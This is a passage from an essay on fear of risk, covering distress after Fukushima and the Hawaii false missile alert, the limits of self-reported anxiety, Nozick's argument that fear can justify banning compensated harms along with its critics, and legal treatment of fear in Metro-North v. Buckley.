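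The Fukushima Health Management Survey sent questionnaires to everyone from the evacuation zone. *Severe Psychological Distress of Evacuees in Evacuation Zone* reports that 73,569 people aged 15 or over (40.7%) replied. The survey used the K6, six questions about how often a person has recently felt nervous, hopeless, worthless and so on, scored from 0 to 24 in total. A score of 13 or more indicates severe distress, and 14.6% of the evacuees reached it. *Psychological distress of residents in Kawauchi village, Fukushima Prefecture* gives the usual figure as about 3%. About a fifth of the evacuees also had high scores on a checklist of trauma symptoms.

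People who answer a survey may be unusually distressed, but that cannot explain the whole difference. The survey went to about 180,600 people, and 8,717 of those who replied had severe distress. Even if no one who failed to reply was severely distressed, the rate would be 4.8%, still above 3%.

None of the six questions mentions radiation, though, and evacuees had plenty of other reasons to feel hopeless. *Psychological distress and the perception of radiation risks* (Suzuki, Yabe and colleagues, 2015) looked for the contribution of fear by statistically comparing evacuees who had suffered similar losses but held different beliefs about the danger. The analysis allowed for age, sex, education, past mental illness and the disaster's effects on work and housing. Those who thought radiation was very likely to harm future generations had roughly twice the odds of severe distress. However, the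 researchers measured beliefs and distress at the same time, and depression can make people pessimistic about radiation just as fear of radiation can make them depressed.

Another way is to look at people who did not have to leave. *Analysis of the Regionality of the Number of Tweets* cites an online survey of 1,793 parents of small children, taken a year after the accident in three regions of Japan, one of them hundreds of kilometres from the plant. Overall, 73.3% said they had been anxious, and 52.7% of those in Fukushima Prefecture reported strong anxiety. These parents had mostly kept their homes, so loss of housing cannot account for the answers. However, a parent who worried for only a weekend could truthfully say she had been anxious.

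The distress may also have reached people too young to fear radiation. *Five-year post-disaster mental changes* studied families in parts of Fukushima with low-level contamination and found psychological symptoms even in toddlers born after the disaster. It attributes the symptoms to mothers' anxiety and exhaustion, which make it harder to be warm and responsive, but adds that a difficult child can also cause a mother stress. Another reason for caution is that the mothers themselves described the children's symptoms, and an unhappy mother may see more wrong with her child.

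Stigma can harm people who aren't afraid themselves, because it comes from other people's fear. An evacuee who understands radiation well and isn't worried about it may still find that nobody wants to sit next to her children at school. In the review by Oe and colleagues, stigma appeared as a cause of poor mental health only in the Fukushima studies. Few of those studies can show how much it contributed, because only 11% of them had a control group, compared with about 55% of the Three Mile Island studies.

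Comparison with other disasters suggests that fear of radiation explains only part of the evacuees' distress. *Mental health and psychological impacts from the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* cites an earlier review of 160 disaster studies, in which 21.6% of the samples from natural disasters showed severe impairment, against 18.5% of those from technological ones. These studies used different measures from the K6, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with Fukushima's 14.6%. But they show that floods and earthquakes can cause similar psychological harm without any lingering invisible danger.

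### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Something similar to the case of the misread gauge happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. At 8:07 a.m., during a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent a real alert to phones across the islands. It said that a ballistic missile was on its way and ended with "This is not a drill." The agency retracted it 38 minutes later, according to *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019).

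There was no missile, evacuation or damage, so any suffering came from the warning and the confusion that followed. To study the effects, the psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver collected 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who followed local organisations, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. They calculated what proportion contained words such as "afraid" or "worried", and compared each user's tweets with that user's earlier ones.

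Warren (2019), in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*, reports that the proportion had hovered around 3% and jumped to about 8% that day. During the 38-minute alert, the anxiety in the tweets grew by 3.4% every quarter of an hour. It kept growing even after the emergency agency and a member of Congress tweeted that the alert was a mistake and 35,000 users shared the correction. Some people had not seen the correction and others didn't believe it. OC Weekly reports that the state's governor knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but took about fifteen minutes to say so because he could not remember his Twitter password.

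After the all-clear, anxiety took about two days to level off. Twitter users who had written no anxious words before the alert took 41 hours to reach a steady level, which was higher than their old one, while users who had written some took only 23 hours. A small group who had been very anxious beforehand wrote fewer anxious tweets afterwards. Jones and Silver say that anxiety stayed raised for at least seven days. This is compatible with the shorter figures because anxiety could stop falling after two days and still be above normal.

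Jones and Silver suggest that the most anxious users may have gained perspective from imagining how much worse things could have been. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. People selected because they were unusually anxious for six weeks will tend to be calmer in the next few weeks whatever happens, and people selected because they used no anxious words could not use fewer later. The difference between the groups may therefore have less to do with personality than it seems to.

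The rise and fall for users as a whole is harder to explain away, although it still measures words rather than feelings, and someone who tweets about how afraid everyone was may be enjoying the story. But the study does establish that a false warning can frighten many people and that correcting it does not end the fear at once. It gives much less support to the idea that false alarms commonly cause lasting injury. A friend of the OC Weekly reporter was anxious for a few weeks because she had realised she could not have reached her father to say goodbye, but the tweets cannot show how many others reacted as she did.

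### Worry about the climate and about crime

Unlike a nuclear accident or a missile alert, climate change does not begin on a particular day, and people who fear it cannot wait for an all-clear. In *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 online, 1,000 in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. Worry and disruption tended to be greater in poorer countries.

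The 45% includes anyone who reported an effect on at least one of a list of activities, such as eating, sleeping, studying and having fun. Someone who occasionally lost concentration in class counted as much as someone who had stopped eating, so the figure doesn't show that fear of climate change is among the most common causes of disability in young people. The survey also had no comparison group and took place only once, so it could not show whether climate change had made respondents anxious or whether those who were already anxious had started to worry about it.

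Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions of nearly 16,000 Americans in the same age range. About 58% were very or extremely worried and 38% reported an effect on daily life, so the first survey's results were not peculiar to its sample. But the questions were still imprecise. Whitmarsh and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety*, used a scale that asks about specific symptoms, such as nightmares, crying and trouble sleeping because of climate change. Most of the British adults they surveyed were worried about the climate, but only a small minority scored high on the scale, and young people were more likely to do so. Worry can be real and widespread while incapacity is much rarer, so surveys that report only worry are a poor guide to how many people are incapacitated.

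Criminologists have argued about this question for decades. For years, the standard survey asked people whether they were "very", "fairly", "not very" or "not at all" worried about becoming a victim of crime, but not how often they worried or how the worry affected them. Researchers who asked more detailed questions in the British Crime Survey found two different experiences behind the same answers. Some people, mostly in high-crime areas, had episodes of fear, which were usually brief and not very frequent. In safer places, worry was more often a background unease, mixed with disapproval of how the neighbourhood or the country was changing. Someone who reports being "very worried" about burglary may therefore have lost no sleep over it.

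Jackson and Gray (2010), in *Functional Fear and Public Insecurities about Crime*, asked Londoners how worrying about crime affected them. About a quarter of those who were worried took precautions, felt safer as a result, and said that neither the worry nor the precautions made their lives worse. The other three-quarters did not meet all of these conditions, so they included people whose lives fear had damaged as well as people who had taken no precautions.

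### What people can report about their own fear

Almost all of these findings depend on self-reports, usually made some time after the feeling. The psychologists Robinson and Clore argued in 2002 that people asked about an emotion they are not currently feeling fall back on general beliefs, such as "I'm a worrier" or "anyone would be frightened by that". A survey about crime, the climate or artificial intelligence may therefore measure how frightening people think something is rather than how much fear they feel.

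People are also bad at identifying what causes their distress. A mother near Three Mile Island can report accurately that she sleeps badly, but she can't know how she would have slept without the accident. She may blame the accident for insomnia caused by her marriage, or make the opposite mistake. Only comparison groups or measurements from before the event can correct such errors. Hawaii's false missile alert is one of the few cases with good earlier measurements, because people had been tweeting for weeks beforehand without knowing that anyone would study them.

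Another problem is that only 41% of the mothers returned the last questionnaire. Dew and Bromet found that these women had been much like the others at the first interview in 1979, but the two groups may have differed by 1989. If every woman who dropped out had belonged to the low-distress group, the share with renewed distress would be 38 of 267, or 14%, instead of 35%.

Finally, two people who both circle "3" may not be suffering equally, because one may call moderate what the other would call unbearable. This matters less when researchers follow the same person over time, as at Three Mile Island, than when they compare countries, as the climate surveys do.

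### Uncertainty and control

Uncertainty seems to make waiting worse. In *Dread of uncertain pain*, Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers one signal that always meant a shock and another that meant a shock half the time. The uncertain signal made them more anxious, although on average it brought half as much pain.

*Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident* reports a similar pattern after a real poisoning. Researchers surveyed 500 local people after the nerve agent Novichok poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Some 40.6% had moderate or high anxiety, although only 5.2% thought there was any risk to their own health. People were more likely to be anxious if they could not rule out that they, or their friends and relatives, had come into contact with the poison. This fits the guess that a vague letter would have worried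 the plant's neighbours more than a definite figure, at least if the figure was low and they believed it.

The evidence on control is weaker than people often assume. The mothers with renewed distress had felt less in control of their lives at the first interview, averaging 3.06 on a four-point scale against 3.20 for the others. This difference is small and, on its own, could easily be chance. These mothers were also more likely to have thought the plant dangerous and to have fled in 1979. Their distance from the reactor made no difference.

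Using six such characteristics together, Dew and Bromet assigned 64% of the women to the right group. Guessing "low distress" for every woman would have been right about 65% of the time, but it would have missed all the women who were suffering, whereas their method identified 63% of them. Researchers can say what kinds of people are more at risk, but can't predict with much confidence who will suffer.

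### Getting used to it

Most people seem to adapt to a danger they cannot remove. Workers at Three Mile Island were at first more distressed than other workers, but *The longitudinal mental health impact of Fukushima nuclear disaster exposures* notes that researchers later found no difference. Oe and colleagues found 24 studies of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters that repeated the same mental health measure over time. Eight showed improvement, ten no change, two worsening and four mixed results. In all four studies that grouped people by how their symptoms changed over time, more than half of participants had few symptoms throughout.

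These counts show that steady deterioration is unusual, but not how common recovery is, because "no change" can mean either that people were well all along or that they never recovered.

People can apparently learn to live with a danger even as they come to take it more seriously. Prince-Embury and Rooney (1995), in *Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island*, studied people who had stayed in the area after the reactor restarted. Their symptoms fell between 1985 and 1989, even though they came to feel less in control, trust experts less and fear getting cancer more.

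This seems to conflict with the mothers' renewed distress in the same years, but differences between the samples may explain it. Residents who could not bear the restart had probably moved away, which would leave a calmer group to study in 1989, whereas Bromet's team had chosen its women in 1979 because they had babies. Reminders of the danger also affect distress. *Mental health effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor restart* found that the mothers' symptoms rose when the reactor came back on, especially in those who had suffered from depression or severe anxiety after the accident and already believed they were at risk. Another study of residents found no increase in physical complaints after the restart, although people near the plant had more complaints than a comparison group both before and after it.

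An average can hide all of this. Among the 110 mothers who answered to the end, the average symptom score stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 in all five main rounds, on a scale that runs to 4. It was almost the same on the tenth anniversary as nine months after the accident. That average does not show the 38 women who had recovered and then fallen ill with worry again.

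## Can fear justify forbidding an act whose victims would be fully compensated?

A society could forbid acts that cause fear, or it could allow them and make the people responsible pay for the damage. Evidence that fear can last for years does not settle which it should do.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) argued for forbidding some acts because people would fear them even if every victim were fully compensated. The argument is surprising coming from him, since the book defends a minimal state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. He thought that any larger state would violate people's rights.

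### Why forbid what money can repair?

Nozick pictures a line around each person, enclosing the area that her rights protect. An act that crosses the line without her consent, such as breaking her arm or driving off in her car, is a boundary crossing. Nozick sees nothing to object to if she agrees to the act beforehand.

One system lets people infringe someone's rights without consent as long as they compensate the victim. Another forbids it, which in practice means adding a penalty to the compensation. A man who breaks a window and pays only for new glass has in a sense bought permission to break it, while a fine on top of that would punish him for breaking a rule.

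Full compensation is a payment just large enough to leave the victim no worse off than she would have been without the act. If a broken arm costs a woman $1,200 in treatment and lost wages, and she would accept another $800 for the pain, then $2,000 compensates her fully. Nozick sets aside the problem of knowing how her life would otherwise have gone, and counts only the losses a reasonably prudent victim would suffer.

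If compensation really leaves the victim no worse off, it is hard to see what a penalty is for. One answer is that any system must at least punish attackers who run away without paying, but this gives no reason to punish an attacker who identifies himself and pays.

Nozick also objects to the price the attacker pays. Suppose the attacker would have paid up to $10,000 for permission to break the woman's arm, and she would have accepted $2,000 or more. Both would have gained from a deal in between. By breaking her arm first and paying full compensation of $2,000 afterwards, he keeps the whole $8,000 gain. Market compensation, the amount she would have obtained by bargaining before the act, would usually be more than $2,000, but there is no accepted theory of how much more, and the only accurate way to find out is to let them bargain.

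That is a good reason to make people ask first. But it applies equally to someone who wants to use her car, so it cannot explain why assault seems to call for punishment when many other boundary crossings do not. Nozick appeals to fear to explain this difference.

### The broken arm and the missing car

Nozick imagines a man who hears that somebody slipped outside a house, broke an arm, sued and collected $2,000. The man thinks a broken arm would be well worth the money. Then a stranger tells him that he may break the man's arm some time in the next month. The stranger will pay him $2,000 if he does it and nothing if he decides not to. The man spends the month jumping at noises behind him.

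The injury and the payment are the same in both stories, but in the second the victim also spends a month waiting. If the stranger changes his mind, nobody compensates the victim for the wait.

Other boundary crossings don't cause this dread. Nozick says that if he knew someone might take his car in the next month, and would fully compensate him for the taking and the inconvenience, he would not spend the month afraid.

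A court could make the stranger pay for the fear his threat caused. But if the law allowed anyone to assault anyone at a price, most people would fear an attack by somebody or other, rather than by a particular person who had threatened them. A victim could ask her attacker to pay for her months of worry as well as for her arm, but Nozick doubts that he owes her for the worry, since it began before he had anything to do with her. Even if he did pay, people who were just as frightened but were never attacked would not be compensated for their fear.

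Nozick distinguishes private wrongs from wrongs with a public component by whether people fear them even when they know they would be fully compensated. A private wrong, such as taking a car, does not cause this fear, so only the injured person needs to be compensated. Assault has a public component because people fear it even when they expect full compensation, which gives the public a legitimate interest in stopping it.

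In a footnote, Nozick limits the argument to acts that cross the boundary of somebody's rights. Other acts may make people's lives worse without giving anyone grounds to forbid them. A novelist who writes a convincing story about a murderer in the suburbs may frighten more people than a real mugger does, but only the mugger has crossed a boundary, so on Nozick's view the readers' fear is no reason to ban the book.

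The same footnote is also about someone who worries that she will one day foolishly agree to let a stranger break her arm. She can protect herself by making a contract that rules it out, but she cannot ask for a ban on everyone else's agreements.

### A town where assault has a price

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, the law allows assault if the attacker pays full compensation. In one year, 20 assaults each break an arm, and the attackers pay $2,000 per arm. Every resident also suffers fear that $50 would just make up for.

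The attackers pay $40,000 for the injured arms, plus $1,000 if they also compensate their victims for the fear felt beforehand. The other 9,980 residents receive nothing for their fear, which amounts to only $50 each but totals $499,000, more than twelve times the payment for the injuries.

Nozick's complaint is about who bears the harm, and it applies even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Suppose each attacker enjoys his assault so much that it is worth $30,000 to him. The total benefit is then $600,000, and the total harm, counting both broken arms and fear, is $540,000. Someone who compared only the totals would call the assaults worthwhile. But the attackers get the $600,000, while nearly all the harm falls on people who did not consent and received nothing.

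But if the attackers gain $600,000 and do $540,000 of harm, they could compensate everyone in the town and still make a profit. Nozick considers this possibility after one that would cost the attackers less.

### Buying silence

Reports of assaults make people think they may be next. So an attacker might compensate his victim at once and also bribe her to keep quiet. The other residents would not hear about the assault and would stay as calm as before.

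Nozick replies that people would still know what the law allowed. In a town where every victim keeps quiet, a resident who has heard of no assaults cannot tell whether there have been none this year or 200, so she has lost information that might have reassured her.

He admits that a ban would be hard to enforce against such attackers, since a victim satisfied with her compensation will not go to the police. But that is a practical problem, and it arises with any offence that nobody wants to report.

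His reply works only if the residents know the rule. If officials secretly tolerated paid assaults while telling everyone that assault was a crime, nobody would be afraid, and the argument from fear would give no more reason to object than it does when a company hides a leak.

### Paying the whole town

Nozick next imagines someone who announces that he will commit a certain act whenever he likes, and that he will compensate both his victims and everyone the announcement frightens. If one rich man committed all 20 assaults in the town, he would owe $540,000, or $27,000 for each arm he broke, which some people, though few, could afford.

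One of Nozick's two replies is that people would know the law permitted such announcements and would worry about those they had missed. No particular announcer would have caused this worry, so no one would owe compensation for it. This applies his original argument about assaults to announcements. But Nozick concedes that fears at this level may be too "attenuated and insubstantial" to justify a ban. This means that uncompensated fear has to reach a certain size before it can justify forbidding anything, though he does not say what size.

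His other reply returns to the difference between full and market compensation. People judge a fear very differently once it is over. In December, after a safe year, a resident may think $50 makes up for her worry. In January, before she knew how the year would go, she might have asked for $500. If everyone is like her, the fear alone would cost the announcer $5 million at January prices instead of $500,000, and he can find the right figure only by bargaining with 10,000 people.

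A rich enough announcer could avoid much of this difficulty by overpaying. If he gave every resident $5,000, few of them could complain that they would have held out for more. They could still object that he had decided for them what their peace of mind was worth. Nozick thinks that a system of crossing people's boundaries and then paying them uses them as means, and that people suffer from knowing that others may upset their plans at will. Both are serious objections to the announcer, but the objection to using people as means would apply even if he frightened no one.

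### Why would anyone fear a good deal?

The argument assumes that people fear some harms even when they know they will be fully compensated. Nozick finds this puzzling. If someone will receive $500 more than full compensation for a broken arm, then by her own judgement the injury and payment together are good for her, so it is not obvious what she has to fear.

Someone who knows she will be compensated for a broken arm might still fear that the attacker will get carried away and break more than her arm. Nozick removes that worry by supposing that a machine does the breaking, or that she is guaranteed compensation for whatever happens. He expects her to be afraid anyway, because fear is "not a global emotion" and attaches to parts of a package regardless of what the person thinks of the whole. She can therefore fear the break even if she believes the payment will fully make up for it.

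Ordinary experience supports Nozick. A patient may be certain that an operation is worth having and still dread it for weeks. In a note, Nozick asks whether not knowing if the event will happen makes the fear worse, and cites a 1971 review by Martin Seligman and others of research on unpredictable and uncontrollable events. The later experiment by Huang and colleagues on uncertain shocks fits the idea that uncertainty makes fear worse.

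This explains why payment does not prevent fear, but not which harms people fear in this way. Physical pain is the obvious candidate, but Nozick warns that people may also fear humiliation or disgrace that they know someone will pay them for. Even in his car example, whether the owner is afraid depends on her circumstances. Somebody who needs her car to take a sick child to hospital might well spend the month afraid of losing it, whatever the payment afterwards. If enough people were in her position, taking cars would become a wrong with a public component. The line between private and public wrongs therefore moves with people's circumstances, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to make clear which acts are forbidden.

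### Fear and upbringing

People's fear could also depend on their upbringing. Nozick wonders whether people who grew up amid frequent, random assaults would learn to tolerate the danger. If so, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we forbid assault, since a different childhood could remove it. He adds that these people might only seem to tolerate the danger, because their fear could persist as a general tension that nobody notices when everyone is tense.

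In another note, Nozick suggests an intermediate position, that a society could perhaps remove any particular fear but not all fears together. Parents might, for example, raise children to shrug off a beating by making them terrified of looking weak, which would only replace one fear with another. In the same note, he asks whether some fears that no upbringing could remove might still be too irrational for public policy to cater to, but he thinks this would be hard to maintain about fear of bodily harm.

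People seem to get used to some dangers, as residents who stayed near Three Mile Island did, but their adaptation does not show that restarting the reactor was acceptable. Adaptation also creates a problem for Nozick's argument from fear. If a town were violent for long enough, its people might stop being afraid, and the fear that justified a ban on assault would be gone. The ban should not become harder to justify because victims have grown used to being assaulted. Nozick can avoid this result only by relying on his other reasons for forbidding assault.

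### Would the bill alone stop the attacks?

If having to pay compensation deterred nearly every attacker, there might be little fear left. Nozick accepts that his argument from fear would then fail, although the objection about the price would remain.

He gives a simple account of when an attacker can expect to gain from an attack. Let G be the attacker's gain and p the probability that the authorities catch him. If they do, he loses the gain, pays the victim's compensation, C, and the costs of catching and trying him, E, and bears the personal burden of arrest and trial, D. Compensation alone is unlikely to deter him if p × (C + D + E) is less than (1 − p) × G.

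Suppose G and C are both $2,000, D and E total $1,000, and the authorities catch three attackers in ten. An attacker can expect to gain 0.7 × $2,000, or $1,400, and to lose 0.3 × $3,000, or $900, so the attack is worth it to him. Adding a penalty of $2,000 raises the expected loss to $1,500, so he does slightly better by not attacking. If the authorities catch only one attacker in four, the expected gain is $1,500 and the expected loss is $1,250 even with the penalty, so some people will still attack.

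Penalties also affect people who do not try to escape. When attackers pay openly, full compensation deters everyone who would gain less from an assault than the victim loses, but not those who would gain more. Nozick thinks a just punishment takes away whatever gain is left after the attacker has compensated his victim, so that nobody can expect to benefit from an assault.

A ban might not make people feel safe. Nozick says people would still be afraid if attacks were frequent and unpredictable despite the law. They might also still be afraid if attacks were rare. If the townspeople are like the volunteers in the countdown experiments, a ban that cut assaults from 20 a year to five might reduce each person's fear only from $50 to $40. It would prevent 15 assaults a year and $100,000 worth of fear, but leave $400,000 worth. A ban may still be the best policy, but Nozick offers no evidence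 of how much fear it would prevent.

### Punishing one person for everyone's fear

Nozick asks, with reason, whether his argument is "too utilitarian". Elsewhere in the same chapter, he objects to utilitarian theories of punishment, which set penalties by adding up the unhappiness of criminals and victims. Yet here he justifies punishing a man partly by the unhappiness of people the man has never met.

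Suppose that merely knowing assault is legal would cause each of the town's 10,000 residents $40 worth of fear, and that the year's 20 assaults raise this to $50. If the assaults contribute equally, each adds $5,000 of fear across the town, which a strict system could charge to the attacker. But the remaining $400,000 comes from assault being legal. No attacker caused that fear, so an attacker might fairly object to being penalized for it.

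Nozick answers that we have to consider the consequences of not forbidding an act as well as those of the act itself. He thinks this is obvious once stated, though he admits that it departs from the natural assumption that only the act's own effects matter.

It also fits badly with the way Nozick usually argues. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz describes him as appealing to our beliefs about when one person, acting alone in a state of nature (an imagined condition without a government), may use force against another. Rabinowitz notes that the two people's relations are free of complications such as earlier acts of a state. The fear that comes from a general permission doesn't appear in a case with only two people, but only when we compare whole systems of rules.

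In one hypothetical case, a man rows out to a lighthouse, drugs the keeper and breaks his arm while he sleeps. He leaves generous compensation and never does anything like it again, and the keeper tells nobody. Nobody is afraid before or after the attack. Most people would still say the man deserves punishment. Nozick could reply that a rule allowing such attacks would frighten anyone who knew about it. That may be true, but it seems strange to make the keeper's complaint depend on how other people would feel about a rule.

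A better defence of Nozick is that the attacker has crossed a boundary, so he is not an innocent person whom the law sacrifices to calm others. His act against the victim makes him liable to some response, and the town's fear helps to determine whether he should only pay compensation or also face a penalty. The argument seems to support only this limited role for fear, which does not explain why assault is wrong.

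Some of Nozick's libertarian critics think he never needed to appeal to fear. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, cites Randy Barnett, who objected in 1977 that compensation can never make it permissible to violate a right; only the right-holder's consent can. If Barnett is correct, the law should forbid the attack on the lighthouse keeper simply because the keeper did not agree to it, regardless of how anyone else felt.

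Robert Paul Wolff, whom Warren also quotes, criticised Nozick in the same year from the opposite political side. Wolff thought that anyone who took Nozick's idea of rights seriously would have to forbid every boundary crossing without consent, whatever the compensation. People would then hardly be able to move for fear of encroaching on one another. Nozick avoids this by compromising, but in Wolff's view he relies only on his intuitions to decide where to stop.

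Nozick gives reasons for not forbidding everything. If the law punished accidental boundary crossings, people could never be sure of staying out of trouble, however careful they were, so a ban meant to relieve one kind of insecurity would create another. Sometimes it is also impossible or very expensive to ask first. The person whose consent is needed may be in a monastery under a vow of silence, or nobody may know who she is. Paying compensation afterwards may then be acceptable for crossings that people do not fear, if the benefits are great enough. But Nozick admits that he has no precise rule for deciding how great the benefits must be, so Wolff has a point.

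Warren sides more with Barnett. He describes a version of the strict view that makes exceptions where consent is impossible, where a moral catastrophe is imminent, or where one crossing prevents another, though he doubts some of these. He also objects that compensation without consent requires a just price that no market has set. That objection also applies to the town, where the $50 figure was arbitrary. In practice, somebody would have to choose the price for people who had never agreed to sell.

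### Many dangers, each too small to notice

Running a railway or a chemical works creates a risk that somebody will be hurt, whereas an assault is certain to hurt its victim. Nozick points out that people may not fear an act that carries a small chance of a terrible outcome, even if the outcome itself would terrify them. But many such acts together may frighten them.

Suppose that people worry about a danger only if it gives them at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year. Fifty plants near a town each give residents a 1 in 100,000 chance. No single plant would worry anyone, but together they create a chance of about 1 in 2,000, so the residents are afraid. Closing one plant would not calm them, but closing all 50 would be excessive, because any nine could run without frightening anybody.

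It is hard to hold any of the owners responsible for this fear, because each can truthfully say that his plant alone would have alarmed no one and that people would be just as alarmed if he shut it down. The same could be true of several companies developing AI. Nozick thinks the fear gives a reason to limit the total, but it does not determine which plants should close. A government could tax each plant, or decide which were the most valuable and forbid the rest, but Nozick is asking what people may do before there is a government, when nobody has the authority to make such a decision. He hopes some process might bring the total down without central direction, but does not know of one.

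In a note, he considers forbidding every act that could form part of a frightening total, which would rule out most car journeys. He remarks that this would cast "a very wide net indeed".

The idea of a threshold may also be too simple. If people react to the mere possibility of a danger, one plant might frighten them almost as much as 50. The first owner would then be responsible for most of the fear and later owners for very little.

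### When does a risk cross a boundary?

Whether fear is a reason to forbid the plants depends on whether they cross anyone's boundary, and a plant that has not yet hurt anybody may not have crossed one. Nozick looks for a principle to settle this question but does not find one.

Perhaps an act violates a person's rights if the harm it risks to her, weighted by its probability, exceeds some limit, but the limit is hard to set. In the natural rights tradition that Nozick works in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the limit is a penny's worth of harm, and a death counts as $5 million of harm, an act violates someone's rights if it gives her more than a 1 in 500 million chance of dying. A limit that low might forbid almost everything people do near one another. Any higher limit seems arbitrary, since the tradition allows no minimum for theft. Nozick suggests that a satisfactory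 theory might draw the line using considerations other than probability, but says nobody has produced one.

He suggests that imposing a risk might itself count as crossing a boundary, perhaps because the person knows about the risk and is afraid of it. This causes trouble for his own position, because the footnote about assault required a boundary crossing before anyone's fear could count. If fear can turn a risk into a boundary crossing, it can satisfy that requirement by itself, so the requirement no longer limits when fear counts.

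The libertarian complaint about fear is strongest here. Warren quotes Murray Rothbard, who wrote in 1977 that if people may use force against others whose risky activities they fear, "the sky is the limit" and any tyranny can be justified. Warren and Rothbard were mainly concerned with a later stage of Nozick's argument, in which a dominant protection agency stops outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable or knows too little about. Warren objects that this permits coercion even when nobody knows how great the danger is.

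Warren prefers the ordinary idea of an aggressive action to a limit on probability. An armed robber who tries to enter a house has begun to attack the people inside, so they may defend themselves even though his gun might not be loaded. Known robbers who meet for pizza have only made a robbery more likely, so nobody may use force against them yet. This idea works well for robbers but is less helpful for a chemical plant with rusting valves. The plant's owner is not attacking anyone in the ordinary sense but may kill more people than the robbers would.

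Nozick's argument needs a test for risky acts that does not depend on fear. One possible test is whether the outcome would cross a boundary if it happened. Poisoning people would, so the rusting valves meet the test. A disturbing novel poisons nobody, so the novelist could not be banned from writing it, however many readers lose sleep. We could then take fear into account when deciding how to treat the owner of the works. But every careful driver would also meet the test, since a collision would cross a boundary too. The test keeps fear alone from justifying a ban, but it does not establish how much risk is too much.

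### Forbid it, pay those harmed, or pay everyone exposed

Nozick describes three ways of treating an act that risks crossing a boundary. The law could forbid the act and punish it even if nothing goes wrong. It could allow the act as long as the person responsible compensates anyone who is actually harmed. Or it could allow the act as long as he compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

The leaking plant shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the company had known beforehand that its process would give each of the 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal illness, and that the law valued a death at $5 million. Leaving aside any payment for fear, the results would be as follows.

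| Rule | If nobody falls ill | If one neighbour dies |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the process | The company pays a penalty | The company pays a penalty and compensation |
| Pay those harmed | The company pays nothing | The company pays $5 million to the dead person's estate |
| Pay everyone exposed | The company pays each neighbour $5,000 | The company pays each neighbour $5,000 |

Forbidding the process protects people best, but forbidding risky acts in general would stop many that would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without an accident. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, in a society where nearly everyone depends on a car, Nozick thinks they owe him compensation for the disadvantage, such as the cost of taxis. In his view, they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. A factory's neighbours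 also owe its owner nothing for refusing to let him use an unusually dangerous process, if he has other ways to make a living. The company could therefore expect no payment from its neighbours.

Paying everyone exposed seems the fairest of the three. It is also the only option that pays neighbours who were in danger but stayed well, so only it could compensate them for their fear. Nozick briefly asks whether handing out tranquillisers might do instead. Paying everyone would take a lot of paperwork. If each of the 50 plants owed something to each of the town's 10,000 residents, someone would have to calculate 500,000 payments every year, plus those owed by every driver and everyone who lit a bonfire. Central records and a single net payment every few months would help, but Nozick still thinks the scheme would be enormously cumbersome.

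Charles Fried proposed a simpler arrangement in 1970. People would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each of them needs to impose such risks in pursuing his own aims. Each would in effect compensate the others for the risks he creates by accepting the risks they create. Nozick finds this workable but somewhat unfair. A child killed by a car has borne the risks of other people's driving without ever having the chance to drive, and it does not help her that every adult driver once ran the same risk.

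Paying only those harmed is far cheaper, since most risky acts harm nobody. It may work well enough for a broken leg. But it does not compensate people who escape harm for their fear, and it fails when the harm is death, because the victim is no longer there to receive the money. Payments to relatives or her favourite charity do not make up for her own loss. If nothing can compensate a person for dying, Nozick thinks the next best thing may be to pay everyone exposed to the risk while they are alive, whether or not they feel fear.

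He also describes a way to give the victim something under the cheaper rule, which pays only those harmed. While she is alive, she can sell the right to any compensation that her death would bring. A neighbour with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and a $5 million payment attached to her death could sell that right for up to $5,000, less an allowance for the buyer's interest and profit, and spend the money at once. Everyone exposed to the risk would then receive money.

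Nozick thinks people might find this reasonably satisfactory in advance, but he accepts that it would not fully compensate anyone who died. A neighbour who fell ill would get the same $5,000 as those who stayed healthy. The price would also include nothing for the seller's fear, because the buyer pays for the chance of a death and her fear doesn't matter to it. Knowing that a company would collect $5 million if she died could add to her fear.

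## When does the law compensate or forbid causing fear?

American and English judges have mostly chosen the cheapest of Nozick's three ways of treating a risky act, which is to allow it and compensate the people it harms. They have then had to decide whether someone who is frightened but healthy counts as harmed. They have usually said no, more because of what it would cost to compensate people for fear than because of any view about whether fear is bad for them.

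### Fright and dread

Michael Buckley repaired steam pipes under Grand Central Terminal in New York for the Metro-North railroad. In the mid-1980s, he spent about an hour each working day tearing off insulation containing asbestos. He and his colleagues came out of the tunnels so white with dust that people called them "the snowmen of Grand Central". Nobody told them what the dust was until a safety class in 1987. Buckley then began to fear cancer. His check-ups found nothing wrong, but one expert thought the dust had added 1% to 5% to his chance of dying from an asbestos-related disease, and another estimated 1% to 3%.

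In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that Buckley, a railroad worker, could recover nothing for his distress unless he developed symptoms of a disease, even though the railroad admitted negligence. His suit, which also sought the cost of future check-ups, was a test case for up to 140 workers.

Buckley had sued under a 1908 federal statute that lets railroad workers claim for an "injury" caused by their employer's negligence. The Court interpreted "injury" in light of the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Under the common law, people generally can't recover damages for distress caused by carelessness, with some exceptions. One covers distress that accompanies a physical injury. Another, the "zone of danger" test, covers people who suffer a physical impact or are in immediate danger of physical harm.

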